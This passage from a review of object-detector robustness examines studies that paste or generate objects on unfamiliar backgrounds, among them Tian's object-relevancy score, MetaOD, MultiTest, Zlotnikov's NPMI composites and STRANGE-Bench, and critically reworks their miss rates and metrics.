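A detector that misses the elephant at every position but makes no other errors would have 0% affected positions at every threshold, while one that always finds the elephant but often loses the cup could have a high percentage. The first picture in the living-room series may show a miss that the score does not count, because its elephant goes undetected and Rosenfeld and colleagues mention no change to the other objects.

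A spurious box can also leave S unchanged. If the detector misses the elephant and reports a kite on an empty wall, the kite uses the allowance meant for the elephant, and S stays at 1. If the detector finds the elephant and also reports the kite, S falls to 0.75. A detector that makes both mistakes can therefore score higher than one that only reports the false kite.

The table still works as a measure of disturbance, but the 20.6% can't be used as the share of pasted objects that a detector misses, or as the success rate of an attacker who wants to hide an object by moving it. Such an attacker needs the detector to miss the pasted object, and the table doesn't show how often that happens.

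The missing count would have been easy to make, because the experimenter knows where the elephant is at each position and only has to check whether the detector reports a correct box there.

Zlotnikov and colleagues do count misses of the object they edit, and their test of moving objects within the same photograph closely resembles the 2018 experiment with copies. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, moving the objects increased the number of misses by 40.7% for a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone and reduced it by 0.2% for YOLO26M.

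## Finding the objects, backgrounds and positions that cause failure

Rosenfeld and colleagues paired photographs at random and tried every position on a grid, which took about a thousand detector runs for each pair. Later researchers tried to predict which objects, backgrounds and positions would make a detector fail, to find more failures with fewer runs. But they count different things as failures, and most of their figures don't measure how often a detector misses the pasted object.

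### Two rules for testing a model

Tian and colleagues, who named image transplanting, borrowed a software engineering method called metamorphic testing, which lets a tester find bugs without knowing the right answer for any particular input. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then checks for that effect. For example, someone testing a sine function may not know the sine of 1.3, but does know that sin(π + x) must equal −sin(x). If the function's outputs break this rule, it has a bug.

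Tian and colleagues proposed two rules for images. A model's answer should stay about the same when only the background changes, and it should change when the object disappears but the background stays. A model that recognises a computer mouse mostly from the desk around it breaks the first rule when it fails to recognise the mouse on a beach, and the second when it still reports a mouse after someone has erased it from the desk.

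Each picture was tested with 38 edits. Twenty-five kept the object: 12 pasted it onto new backgrounds, 12 blended it into the same backgrounds, and one turned everything around it grey. The other 13 removed the object.

### The object-relevancy score

To measure how well a model follows the two rules, Tian and colleagues calculate an object-relevancy score. For an image classifier, the score depends on the probability that the model gives the correct label, and on that label's rank among all the labels. Let *p* and *j* be the probability and rank for the original picture, and *p′* and *j′* the same quantities for the edited one. For an edit that keeps the object and changes the background, the score is

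preserving score = [1 − max(0, *p* − *p′*) / *p*] × [1 − max(0, 1/*j* − 1/*j′*)]

Suppose the correct label has a probability of 0.8 at rank 1, and a new background lowers this to 0.2 at rank 3. The probability factor is 1 − 0.6/0.8 = 0.25, the rank factor is 1 − (1 − 1/3) = 1/3, and the score is 0.083. For an edit that removes the object, the score is

removal score = [max(0, *p* − *p′*) / *p*] × max(0, 1/*j* − 1/*j′*)

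The same fall in probability and rank now gives a score of 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5. The table shows both scores for a picture that starts at probability 0.8 and rank 1.

| Correct label after the edit | Preserving score, if the background changed | Removal score, if the object disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Probability 0.8, rank 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability 0.5, rank 1 | 0.625 | 0 |
| Probability 0.2, rank 3 | 0.083 | 0.5 |
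| Probability near 0, rank 500 | near 0 | near 1 |

A model that relies on the object should score high on both. Tian and colleagues' formula for the preserving score gives 1 when nothing changes, so it measures similarity, although they call it a distance and write that it should be 0 in that case. They later treat low values as a sign that the model ignores the object, which agrees with the formula.

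The preserving scores are averaged by type of edit, so the single grey picture counts as much as all 12 pasted ones combined. An object that the classifier recognises perfectly on grey but on none of the photographic backgrounds has an average preserving score of 1/3. The overall object-relevancy score is the mean of the average preserving score and the average removal score.

Tian and colleagues checked the score against human judgement. They took 100 pictures that the classifier ResNet-152 labelled correctly with a probability of at least 0.5, but that had an object-relevancy score of 0.5 or lower. Five students looked at maps of the areas that had influenced each answer and judged whether the answer was problematic. Most of the students found 53.8% of the answers problematic when the score was below 0.1, but only 5.6% when it was between 0.4 and 0.5. At least for this classifier, the score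 seems to match people's judgement of when an answer relies on the wrong part of a picture.

### Low scores on detectors

For detectors, both scores depend on the overlap (IoU) between the reported box and the annotated one. The preserving score is the share of the original IoU that remains after the background changes, up to a maximum of 1. If the IoU falls from 0.9 to 0.72, the score is 0.8. If the detector reports no box there, or a box with a different label, the score is 0. The removal score is the share of the original IoU lost when the object is removed. Neither score uses the detector's confidence.

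On COCO and PASCAL VOC, Tian and colleagues took the objects that the detector had located with an IoU of at least 0.5 and counted those with an overall score of 0.5 or lower.

| Detector | Low scores on COCO | Low scores on PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 27.0% | 28.3% |
| SSD, ResNet-50 | 21.2% | 16.7% |
| SSD, MobileNet | not tested | 21.5% |
| SSD, VGG-16 | not tested | 14.4% |
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 | 15.1% | 8.5% |
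| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 29.1% | 17.4% |

The Faster R-CNN figure for PASCAL VOC comes from only 918 objects, while every other detector located at least 8,000 on that dataset.

These percentages, which run from 8.5% to 29.1%, can include objects the detector never missed. The overall score averages the scores for the two rules, so a detector can score low by breaking either one. Suppose a detector finds a dog on every new background but also reports an equally good box after someone removes the dog. The preserving score is 1 and the removal score is 0, so the average of 0.5 puts the dog in the low group.

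The removal score can also be low for reasons unrelated to the background. Painting over an object in one colour leaves its silhouette, and a detector may respond to that. The removal formula, as written, also doesn't include the predicted label. If a detector reports a couch where the dog had been, and the couch's box overlaps the dog's old box well, this lowers the score much as detecting a dog there would.

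### Choosing objects and backgrounds by score

Tian and colleagues used the scores to choose pictures for their attack on ResNet-152. The attack succeeded if the classifier's top label didn't match the pasted object, so its success rate doesn't measure missed detections.

The attack used the two halves of the score separately. Tian and colleagues preferred donor images with a low preserving score, because the classifier tends to fail to recognize their objects when the background changes. They preferred host images with a low removal score, because the classifier tends to keep the host's label even after its object is removed. In one example, they replaced a cup with eggnog, and the classifier labelled the result "can opener" with a probability of 0.9987.

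The experiment used 50 random pairs of labels, with 100 pictures for each pair. Guided choice succeeded on 3,310 of the 5,000 pictures (66.2%), compared with 1,800 (36.0%) for random choice, and did better on 45 of the 50 pairs. The classifier had labelled all the donor pictures correctly, so the failures did not exist before the move. But the experiment had no control in which the object was pasted into a suitable scene, so the 36.0% may include failures caused by the pasting itself. The gain of 30 percentage points is better evidence that the choice of pictures matters.

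The comparison also leaves out the classifications that guided choice needs. The ImageNet validation set has 50 pictures per label. Scoring each possible donor takes 25 edits and scoring each possible host takes 13, so one pair of labels requires 1,900 classifications. The attacker can reuse the scores, but for a single pair this is far more work than trying 100 random combinations.

A reverse version of the attack succeeded only if the classifier gave the host's old label to a picture that now contained a different object. This is harder because only one wrong label counts. Guided choice succeeded 1,288 times and random choice 629 times. Random choice did better on 14 of the 50 pairs, but both methods rarely succeeded on those pairs.

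### What the 2021 version kept

The journal version, *To What Extent Do DNN-based Image Classification Models Make Unreliable Inferences?* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2021), tests only classifiers and has neither the score nor the attack. It checks only whether each answer breaks a rule. Tian, Ma and colleagues also replaced the photographs used as new backgrounds with plain black, grey and white, and took the majority result of the three. A new photograph adds features of its own, so a tester can't easily tell whether the answer changed because the old background was missing or because the new one was misleading.

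Across 18 ImageNet classifiers, replacing the background with a plain colour changed between 8.8% and 18.8% of correct answers. The classifiers broke the removal rule on only 0.6% to 2.0% of correct answers, keeping the same label with no loss of certainty after a plain colour covered the object.

The classifiers' answers were less reliable for small objects, which would help someone choose what to transplant. Tian and colleagues advise particular care with objects that fill less than 30% of the picture. Of the pictures that broke the background rule for at least one classifier, about 32% did so for only one, and fewer than 3% did so for all 18. A search on one model may therefore find pictures that don't cause failures in another.

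The 2021 version suggests equivalent rules for detectors as future work. The detector percentages and the 66.2% success rate come only from the 2019 version.

### MetaOD's search for positions

Wang's tool MetaOD, which counts only the disturbance of other objects, searches for positions in the host image.

MetaOD starts with a library of objects. For the main experiment, a segmentation model cut 5,843 objects out of 1,000 COCO photographs, and the tool discarded the smallest 90%, which tend to be blurry or incomplete. For each class of object in a host image, such as birds, MetaOD then picks the library object of that class that looks most like the ones already there. To compare pictures quickly, it reduces each one to a short string of bits, called an image hash, and counts the bits that differ.

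Wang introduced this matching to make the test images look natural. MetaOD only inserts objects of a class that the detector already found in the picture, so it never creates a combination like the elephant in the living room. Its errors, like those caused by the copies in the 2018 experiments, show that detectors can fail without any unusual pairing of objects.

Wang compared two ways of choosing positions in a pilot test that inserted a picture of a bird into 50 COCO photographs. The random method placed the bird anywhere, and the guided method placed it close to an object already in the photograph. Over 14,850 images, the random method caused 1,454 errors and the guided method 2,529. The guided method caused more errors on all eight detectors, from 1.3 times as many on Google's service to 2.5 times as many on SSD MobileNet. Wang suggests that a nearby object disturbs the regions or grid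 cells that the detector uses to recognise its neighbour. This fits the way influence falls off with distance in a convolutional network's receptive field.

When MetaOD finds a position that causes an error, it uses bisection to try to move the object towards the centre of the other objects while keeping the error. It tries the centre first. If the error disappears there, it goes back to the halfway point. If the error returns, it tries three-quarters of the way, and so on until the steps become too small to matter. Any position that overlaps another object counts as a failed attempt.

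Bisection works best when the error disappears at one point along the path and doesn't come back. The 2018 elephant pictures suggest that detectors don't always behave this way, since the elephant's score could change sharply from one position to the next. MetaOD can find new positions that cause errors, but it may therefore skip others.

In the main experiment, MetaOD tested eight detectors on 500 COCO photographs. Four were commercial services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM, whose internal workings are not public, and the other four were TensorFlow models. Wang reports errors in 38,345 of 292,206 images, or 13.1%. The table compares this with the pilot and also gives the error rate for the first insertions, before MetaOD moved any objects.

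| Detector | Pilot errors, random position | Pilot errors, near an object | Main test, reported rate | Main test, first insertions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Rekognition | 232 | 432 | 15.6% | 12.3% |
| Google AutoML Vision | 365 | 461 | 14.7% | 11.6% |
| Microsoft Azure Vision | 76 | 167 | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| IBM Vision | 39 | 86 | 11.4% | 8.8% |
| SSD MobileNet | 45 | 112 | 14.0% | 10.6% |
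| SSD Inception | 185 | 310 | 13.7% | 10.6% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet | 218 | 381 | 10.5% | 8.4% |
| Faster R-CNN, Inception-ResNet | 294 | 580 | 14.0% | 10.7% |
| All eight | 1,454 | 2,529 | 13.1% | 10.2% |

The two rates for the main test differ because of how Wang counted the images. MetaOD made ten first insertions for each of the 28,282 objects that the detectors had found, giving 282,820 images, of which 28,959 (10.2%) caused errors. Moving the objects produced another 9,386 images with errors. The reported total of 292,206 images is the first insertions plus these 9,386, so it leaves out the moves that caused no error. The 10.2% is therefore a better estimate of how often a guided insertion causes a detector error.

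Wang checked about 800 of the failing images by hand and found only missed objects and false detections, with no wrong labels or badly placed boxes. MetaOD uses the detector's own earlier output as the correct answer, so an object that the detector overlooked from the start can't count as missed. Wang also retrained a detector on some of the failing images, which slightly improved its accuracy.

### The worst background for each object

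Another approach keeps the object fixed and searches for the background most likely to make the model fail. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, did this with classifiers on ImageNet-9, whose nine broad classes include dogs, insects and vehicles. They cut the main object out of each photograph and placed it on backgrounds from photographs of other classes, after covering each background's original object with strips copied from the rest of the picture. An attack succeeded if the classifier chose the background's class, for example by labelling a dog as an insect when it was placed on a leaf from an insect photograph.

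For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background had this effect. Some backgrounds worked on many objects. The most effective insect background made a ResNet-50 classifier choose "insect" for 52% of the objects that were not insects, and all the insect backgrounds together did so for about 67%. Most insect backgrounds were much weaker, but an attacker who finds one of the few strong ones can reuse it on many objects.

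Errors are much less common on random backgrounds. The same type of classifier, trained on these nine classes, was right 89.9% of the time when an object's background came from its own class, and 75.6% of the time when the background came from a random class. An unsuitable background therefore lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points on average.

The worst-case figure depends on how many backgrounds the researcher tries. If an object fails on 1% of backgrounds and the backgrounds are chosen independently at random, the chance that at least one of 100 causes a failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 400 backgrounds it is about 98%. The worst-case figure can therefore be high even when the average failure rate is low. It is relevant to an attacker who can try many backgrounds, but it is a poor guide to how often a classifier will fail in ordinary use.

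Xiao and colleagues also tested only classifiers. A background that makes a classifier choose "insect" may not mislead a detector, which could report the dog and ignore the leaf. Someone could search in the same way for backgrounds that hide an object from a detector, but would have to score each one by whether the detector still reported a correct box for the object.

### Searches that count misses of the inserted object

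Some recent work does count misses of the inserted object in its score, but it uses rendered or generated objects instead of ones copied from photographs. In *MultiTest*, Gao, Ma and colleagues (2024) inserted cars rendered from 3D models into driving scenes from KITTI, a dataset of camera images and matching laser scans. They placed the cars on the road and adjusted their colours to the scene. A result counts as correct only if the detector still finds the original objects and also finds the inserted car.

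The search scores each edited scene with a fitness function:

fitness = 0.5 × missed objects + 0.25 × false detections + 0.25 × box error

Missed objects count for more when they are nearby, because a car that fails to detect a close obstacle is more likely to hit it. Each missed object adds 1 − *d*/*d*ₘₐₓ to its part of the sum, where *d* is its distance and *d*ₘₐₓ is the range of the laser scanner. With a range of 100 metres, a missed car 20 metres away adds 0.8 and one 80 metres away adds 0.2. The search inserts up to three cars, with up to five attempts for each. If an insertion raises the fitness, the search keeps it and adds the next car to the new scene. Otherwise, it discards the insertion and tries again.

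Gao and colleagues measured the effect as the drop in AP, averaged over the systems they tested. Guided insertion lowered AP by 18 to 23 points, depending on whether the task was to draw boxes in the image or in 3D space. Random insertion lowered it by 9 to 11 points. The guided search keeps the scenes with the most serious errors, so its larger drop shows that the search is efficient, not that inserted cars usually have this effect.

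These drops also don't show how often the detectors missed the inserted cars. Both AP and the fitness function cover all the labelled objects in a scene, so an insertion can raise the fitness by making the detector miss a different car. An original car stays in the evaluation until the inserted ones hide more than 90% of it, so some of the misses may happen because inserted cars hide the original ones. *MultiTest* counts an object as missed only if no reported box overlaps it at all, which is a narrower definition than most detection benchmarks use. A box that overlaps the object too little counts as a box error instead.

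*Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) applies a similar rule to laser scans that several vehicles share, and adds a rule for deletion. A detector should find an inserted object and should not find a deleted one. These rules are close to the two that Tian and colleagues proposed for photographs, but the test scenes are made of 3D points, with no photographic background.

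A search can also focus on failures that happen reliably. *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (2024) does this with generated pictures of cars in different positions and orientations. For each of 1,200 scenes, the researchers generated several pictures from different random starting points and calculated the probability that the detector produced no sufficiently accurate box labelled "car". They took the median over the pictures, then averaged the result over several IoU requirements.

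Using the median keeps a single bad picture from deciding the score. If the probability of a miss is 0.9 in one picture and 0.1 in two others, the mean is 0.37 but the median is only 0.1. A scene gets a high score only if the detector fails on most versions of it. For transplanting, this would help distinguish combinations of object and background that reliably cause a miss from a paste that happened to go wrong.

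Testing many different objects in the same scenes can also show where to search. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* took 179 street photographs that each had one labelled object, and used an image generator to replace that object with each of 20 unusual ones in turn. Removing failed attempts left 3,539 objects. Grounding DINO, prompted with the word "object", missed 582 of them (16.4%) at a confidence threshold of 0.1 and an IoU requirement of 0.5. It missed 25 of the 179 real objects (14.0%).

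The detector missed nearly every object in a few scenes and no objects in most scenes. The difficult scenes stayed the same when the researchers changed the generator's settings. They concluded that an object's location affected detection more than what the object was. If this also holds for transplanted photographs, trying more places for one object would find misses faster than trying more objects in one place.

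## How often current detectors miss objects on unfamiliar backgrounds

Searching for failures finds many, but it doesn't measure how often a detector fails on backgrounds that weren't chosen to fool it. Two papers from 2026 come closer to measuring this. Zlotnikov and colleagues put photographed objects on new backgrounds and counted how many more objects five detectors missed. Gairola and colleagues compared detectors' accuracy on scenes where objects appear with the things they usually appear with and on scenes where they don't. Both papers use the same score to rank combinations from familiar to unfamiliar.

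### A score for familiarity

Normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) measures how much more or less often than chance two things appear together. For an object *o* and a type of scene *s*, the formula is

NPMI(*o*, *s*) = log₂ [*P*(*o*, *s*) / (*P*(*o*) × *P*(*s*))] ÷ (−log₂ *P*(*o*, *s*))

Here *P*(*o*) is the share of photographs that contain the object, *P*(*s*) is the share that show the scene, and *P*(*o*, *s*) is the share that do both. A score of 0 means the object is as common in that scene as anywhere else. The maximum score, 1, means the two always appear together, and the score falls towards −1 as *P*(*o*, *s*) approaches 0.

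Suppose that out of 1,000 photographs, 100 show a kitchen and 50 contain a toaster. If toasters were equally common in kitchens and elsewhere, we would expect five photographs to show both, because 0.1 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 5.

| Kitchens with a toaster | *P*(*o*, *s*) | Compared with chance | NPMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.04 | 8 times as often | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.005 | equally often | 0 |
| 1 | 0.001 | a fifth as often | −0.23 |

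As the last row shows, a mildly negative score can already describe a rare combination.

Zlotnikov and colleagues calculated this score for each pairing of the 80 COCO classes with 365 types of scene. They ran YOLO-World, a text-prompted detector like Grounding DINO, over the Places365 photographs and recorded which classes it found in each. Pizza scored 0.87 with pizzerias, about 0 with indoor pubs and −0.18 with zen gardens.

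Using a detector to judge which backgrounds are unfamiliar could bias the results. If YOLO-World tends to miss elephants in living rooms, elephants will look even rarer there than they are, and some of the "unfamiliar" backgrounds will be ones on which detectors already perform poorly. Zlotnikov and colleagues recalculated the scores from the output of each of the five detectors they tested, and the new scores correlated with the originals at 0.68 to 0.78. That is reasonable agreement, but the detectors could all miss the same objects on the same backgrounds.

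### The same objects on new backgrounds

The main test used 1,079 COCO photographs with one labelled object each. The objects came from 30 classes, including vehicles, animals and furniture but not food or small accessories. Zlotnikov and colleagues put each object on 30 backgrounds, from the least to the most compatible, to make 32,370 composites. They counted an object as missed if the detector reported no correct box at a confidence threshold of 0.25 and an IoU threshold of 0.5. The table compares each detector's results on the composites and the original photographs.

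| Detector | Missed detections | False positives | Boxes reported | Share of original AP kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | +90.2% | −60.8% | −44.2% | 81% |
| D-FINE-L | +151.5% | −33.2% | −31.2% | 87% |
| YOLO26M | +158.6% | −47.8% | −36.3% | 93% |
| RF-DETR-L | +183.9% | −53.2% | −42.9% | 78% |
| Faster R-CNN | +227.1% | −41.8% | −34.9% | 89% |

Faster R-CNN, the oldest design here, and the recent D-FINE, RF-DETR and YOLO26M all missed many more objects on the new backgrounds. The weakness that Rosenfeld and colleagues illustrated in 2018 has therefore persisted through several generations of detectors.

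False positives also fell. Mistaking a dog for a sheep would have added a false positive, so this suggests that the detectors mostly reported nothing where the object was. Zlotnikov and colleagues attribute most of the losses to the lack of any well-placed candidate box. However, some of the fall in false positives probably comes from the test's design, because the new backgrounds contain no detectable objects, whereas an ordinary photograph has other objects that a detector can get wrong.

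YOLO26M kept 93% of its AP even though its misses rose by 158.6%, so AP alone greatly understates the damage. An object whose score falls below the confidence threshold can still count towards AP, and fewer false positives raise precision.

### Turning percentages into missed objects

A rise of 227.1% means that Faster R-CNN missed 3.27 times as many objects on the new backgrounds as in the original photographs. The number of misses depends on its original miss rate, so the table shows the misses per 100 objects on the new backgrounds for three assumed original rates.

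| Detector | If it missed 5 before | If it missed 10 before | If it missed 20 before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 10 | 19 | 38 |
| D-FINE-L | 13 | 25 | 50 |
| YOLO26M | 13 | 26 | 52 |
| RF-DETR-L | 14 | 28 | 57 |
| Faster R-CNN | 16 | 33 | 65 |

Zlotnikov and colleagues give only relative changes for the new backgrounds, even in the appendix, so a reader can't tell which column is right. Faster R-CNN must have missed at most 31 of every 100 objects in the original photographs, because otherwise the reported increase would put its misses on the new backgrounds above 100%. If YOLO26M had missed 30 of every 100 objects in the original photographs, it would have missed 78 on the new backgrounds and could hardly have kept 93% of its AP, so it probably started with far fewer misses.

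The appendix lists absolute misses only for YOLO26M models that the researchers retrained and then tested on 990 unedited photographs. The list gives 0.123 missed objects per image for the ordinary version. But the misses and the AP add up to exactly 1 in all nine rows, so the misses may have been calculated from the AP rather than counted.

Ranking the detectors by robustness requires their starting miss rates. If one detector goes from 5 misses to 15, its misses increase by 200%. If another goes from 20 to 40, its misses increase by 100%, but it loses twice as many additional objects. Deformable DETR's comparatively small increase may mean that it handles new backgrounds well, or that it already missed a lot of objects.

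### How the choice of backgrounds changes the result

The averages also depend on the formula in the appendix, which weights each stretch of the NPMI scale by its length, regardless of how many backgrounds it contains. Most backgrounds have scores close to 0. In a version of the test with all 80 classes, the middle three fifths of the object–background pairs covered only 20% of the scale, and the most compatible fifth covered 61%. If the main test has a similar spread, its averages give heavy weight to the ends of the scale, where detectors do worse than in the middle.

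Zlotnikov and colleagues ran two more versions to check that their results didn't depend on NPMI. In one, they sorted the backgrounds by how similar phrases such as "a photo of a dog in a kitchen" and "a photo of a dog" are in spelling, which puts the backgrounds in a more or less random order. In the other, they sorted them by the raw frequency of COCO captions that mention both the object and the scene. The table shows the change in misses for each version.

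| Detector | Main test, NPMI | Sorted by spelling | Sorted by raw frequency | All 80 classes, NPMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | +90.2% | +40.0% | −2.2% | +27.1% |
| D-FINE-L | +151.5% | +62.5% | −11.0% | +57.0% |
| YOLO26M | +158.6% | +70.7% | −14.9% | +23.5% |
| RF-DETR-L | +183.9% | +94.8% | +23.0% | +51.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | +227.1% | +125.8% | +19.0% | +71.8% |

The spelling column is probably the best guide to how often detectors miss objects on an arbitrary new background. Its rises are about half those in the main test. A Faster R-CNN that missed 10 of 100 objects before the background changed would miss about 23, compared with about 33 in the main test.

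The raw-frequency column fits the paper's account less well, because three of the five detectors missed fewer objects than in the original photographs. Zlotnikov and colleagues take the column as further confirmation, since every detector reported at least 31.9% fewer boxes. With the raw-frequency score, performance dropped sharply only on backgrounds where the object hardly ever appears, and it levelled off on the rest. A new background may therefore do little harm if the object is reasonably common there, and having no other objects around may even help.

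For the last column, the researchers counted misses of one randomly chosen object in each of the 4,952 labelled COCO validation photographs. The percentage rises are smaller, but this set includes many small objects that detectors often miss anyway. Going from 30 misses to 52 is a 73% rise, yet it adds more misses (22) than going from 8 to 26 (18), which is a 225% rise.

### The best results at middling compatibility

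Comparing the composites with each other controls for their pasted edges. In this comparison, AP and recall were highest at intermediate NPMI scores and fell towards both ends of the scale.

If detectors rely on context, the fall at the low end is expected, but the fall at the high end is odd, since a cow in a pasture should be the easiest case. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that detectors learn narrow patterns for familiar combinations, including the lighting and the object's size and position. A cow pasted into a pasture matches the scene in general but breaks some of these patterns. The detector has learned fewer such patterns for backgrounds with no particular association with cows, so a pasted cow breaks fewer of them.

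To check whether pasting caused the whole pattern, the researchers looked for it in unedited COCO photographs. A classifier assigned each photograph a scene type, and each labelled object got an NPMI score for its compatibility with that scene type. The researchers sorted 36,335 objects by score into five equal groups. All five detectors did best on the middle group. Compared with that group, AP was 23% to 35% lower and misses were 29% to 66% higher in the least compatible group. In the most compatible group, AP was 6% to 14% lower and misses were 8% to 23% higher.

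| Group of unedited objects | Misses per 100 objects, if the middle group has 20 |
|---|---|
| Least compatible fifth | 26 to 33 |
| Middle fifth | 20 |
| Most compatible fifth | 22 to 25 |

These differences are much smaller than the rises on new backgrounds, but they come from real photographs, with no cutting or blending. They support the idea that an unfamiliar scene makes an object harder to detect.

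They don't support the explanation for the high end, however. A cow in an unedited photograph already has the lighting, size and position of a real cow in a pasture, so it can't break those expectations the way a pasted cow does. Something else must lower the results there, possibly crowding. Books, for example, are very common in libraries, where they are small and tightly packed, which makes them hard to detect individually. The five groups contain different objects in different photographs, so differences in size and crowding could also explain part of the fall at the low end.

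### Unusual company in real photographs

Gairola and colleagues applied NPMI to pairs of objects instead of to objects and scenes. They calculated it from COCO's training photographs, in which toasters often appear with microwaves, rarely with cars and never with giraffes. For each class, they treated the 20% of other classes with the highest scores as its typical partners and the 20% with the lowest scores as its atypical partners. They then picked validation photographs in which the class appears with at least one typical partner and no atypical ones, or the reverse.

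Every detector had a higher AP on the typical photographs than on the atypical ones. The gap was 9.5 points for Co-DINO with a ResNet-50 backbone and 5.4 for Co-DINO with Swin-L, a much larger backbone. Training the Swin-L version three times as long barely changed its gap, which was 5.6 points. Grounding DINO scored 57.7 on the typical photographs and 51.4 on the atypical ones, a gap of 6.3. The models that only label images had similar gaps, up to 11.0 points for OpenCLIP, which was trained on about two billion captioned images.

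The comparison by Gairola and colleagues is weaker evidence than moving one object from one background to another. When Zlotnikov and colleagues put a dog on a new background, the dog stays nearly the same. Gairola and colleagues compare 465 typical photographs with 389 atypical ones, which show different objects under different conditions. A toaster near a car might be at a garage sale, half hidden and surrounded by clutter, any of which could make a detector miss it. The AP also covers every labelled object in the photographs, not only the toaster, and doesn't measure how many objects the detector missed.

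Another reason for caution is how the gap changes with the definition of "atypical". If unusual neighboring objects cause the gap, a stricter definition should widen it. The results below are for a Co-DINO with a ResNet-50 backbone and standard training.

| Share of partners in each group | Gap in AP |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9.2 points |
| 40% | 5.1 points |
| 30% | 3.9 points |
| 20% | 9.2 points |
| 10% | 4.9 points |

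The gap appears under every definition of atypical, which is some evidence that the effect is real. But it doesn't grow steadily, so its size seems to depend a lot on which photographs are in each group. The groups are also small. With the 20% definition that Gairola and colleagues chose, 16 of the 80 classes drop out for lack of atypical photographs, and 28 of the remaining 64 have fewer than three atypical photographs each.

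On photographs from Objects365, another large detection dataset, the same Co-DINO had a gap of 2.4 points when the pairs were ranked by COCO's statistics and 4.6 when they were ranked by Objects365's own. For Grounding DINO, the gaps were 2.7 and 3.5. A gap of a few points therefore looks like a safer estimate than the 9.5 from COCO.

### Generated scenes with one to six objects

Nearly half of all possible pairs of object classes never appear together in COCO's validation photographs, so Gairola and colleagues also built STRANGE-Bench, a set of 5,523 generated scenes, each with a main object and up to five others. The image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large made the scenes from captions, and the segmentation model SAM3 located the objects to provide the correct bounding boxes. Because the researchers chose the objects, they could separately vary how many there were and how unusual the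 combination was.

The table gives the AP of the two detectors before any special retraining. In the first row, the main object is alone and only its background changes, from usual to unusual.

| Other objects in the scene | Co-DINO R-50, usual | Co-DINO R-50, unusual | Grounding DINO, usual | Grounding DINO, unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8 | 87.9 | 94.9 | 95.0 |
| One | 90.5 | 87.0 | 95.0 | 94.4 |
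| Two | 87.3 | 79.0 | 93.3 | 89.7 |
| Three | 86.9 | 78.4 | 92.4 | 88.2 |
| Four | 85.5 | 77.3 | 90.9 | 87.2 |

An unusual background alone lowered Co-DINO's AP by 2.9 points and did not lower Grounding DINO's. Adding unusual objects did more harm, mostly from the second one onward. The small effect of the background is hard to reconcile with the large rises in misses on the Places365 backgrounds. One possible reason is that an image generator creates the object and background together, so the lighting and edges match, which removes any difficulty that pasting causes apart from the unfamiliar background. AP may also fail to reflect misses here, as it did for YOLO26M.

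Grounding DINO's AP was 92.4 on scenes whose objects never occur together in COCO, a little over one point lower than on usual scenes with a matching number of extra objects. The never-co-occurring scenes have only one or two extra objects, while the average of 93.3 for usual scenes includes scenes with none to four. Weighting the usual scenes to match raises that average to about 93.6. Surprisingly, Grounding DINO did worse on the merely unusual scenes with two extra objects (89.7) than on the never-co-occurring ones, although more than half of the pairings in those unusual scenes never occur in COCO either. The rarity of a combination evidently doesn't determine how hard it is for this detector.

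Co-DINO had much more trouble. In scenes with four objects, no two of which appear together in COCO's training photographs, its AP was 78.1, compared with 86.9 for four objects that usually go together. With five objects, the scores were 69.9 and 85.5.

Gairola and colleagues' filtering could make the detectors look better than they are. They kept a scene only if SAM3 found every object the caption asked for, so they discarded scenes with objects that even a strong model couldn't find. They also used Grounding DINO to reject scenes with extra or duplicate objects, then tested the same detector on the remaining scenes. This removed scenes in which Grounding DINO would have reported false positives. After filtering, 44.6% of the generated scenes remained in the benchmark.

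### What people see in the same scenes

A detector could score low because the image generator draws badly when the caption is strange. Gairola and colleagues tested this with people, using an earlier version of the benchmark that had gone through fewer checks. Volunteers looked at 200 scenes without boxes and listed every object they could identify. Half of the scenes showed the main object alone in a natural setting, and half showed it with objects that never appear with it in COCO.

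People named the main object in 98.3% of the ordinary scenes and 97.3% of the strange ones. For a DINOv3 model that the researchers had fine-tuned on COCO to list the classes in an image, the rate fell from 98.0% to 67.0%. The objects were therefore easy for people to recognise in both kinds of scene, and the drop comes from the model.

The strange scenes also contained more objects than the ordinary ones, but the final benchmark suggests that extra objects alone have little effect. The same kind of classifier scored 91.3 on scenes with one object, 89.2 on scenes with two extra objects that fit, and 64.2 on scenes with two extra objects that didn't fit.

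DINOv3 draws no boxes here, so the 31 points measure how often a classifier leaves an object off its list, and they don't apply to detectors. On the final benchmark, average AP dropped by 6.3 points from usual to unusual scenes for Co-DINO and by 2.4 for Grounding DINO, while the classifier's score dropped by 22.2. The detectors may have dropped less because they have to produce a box for a specific region, which ties their answers more closely to the object's own pixels.

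In another study, three raters checked 330 scenes for realism, an identifiable main object, correct boxes and unlabelled objects. Usual and unusual scenes passed at similar rates, differing by 2.2 percentage points on average. Overall, the scenes did slightly worse than real photographs, passing all four checks in 87.1% of ratings, compared with 95.5% for COCO images.

Five people, given only the objects' names, rated how often 200 pairs of objects occur together in real life. Their ratings followed NPMI closely, with a rank correlation of 0.81. This suggests that NPMI captures what people mean by an unusual combination, even if it has weaknesses as a guide to what detectors find hard.

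### Unusual objects on real streets

Generated objects in real photographs are an intermediate case between pasted objects and fully generated scenes. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* gives absolute numbers of misses, which the two studies from 2026 mostly lack. The researchers tested five detectors on 179 real objects and on the generated objects that replaced them. The table shows the misses at a confidence threshold of 0.1, including Grounding DINO's 582 misses among 3,539 generated objects. The four detectors that accept text were given the prompt "object".

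| Detector | Real objects missed | Generated objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 25 (14.0%) | 582 (16.4%) |
| OmDet | 27 (15.1%) | 879 (24.8%) |
| MDETR | 38 (21.2%) | 1,334 (37.7%) |
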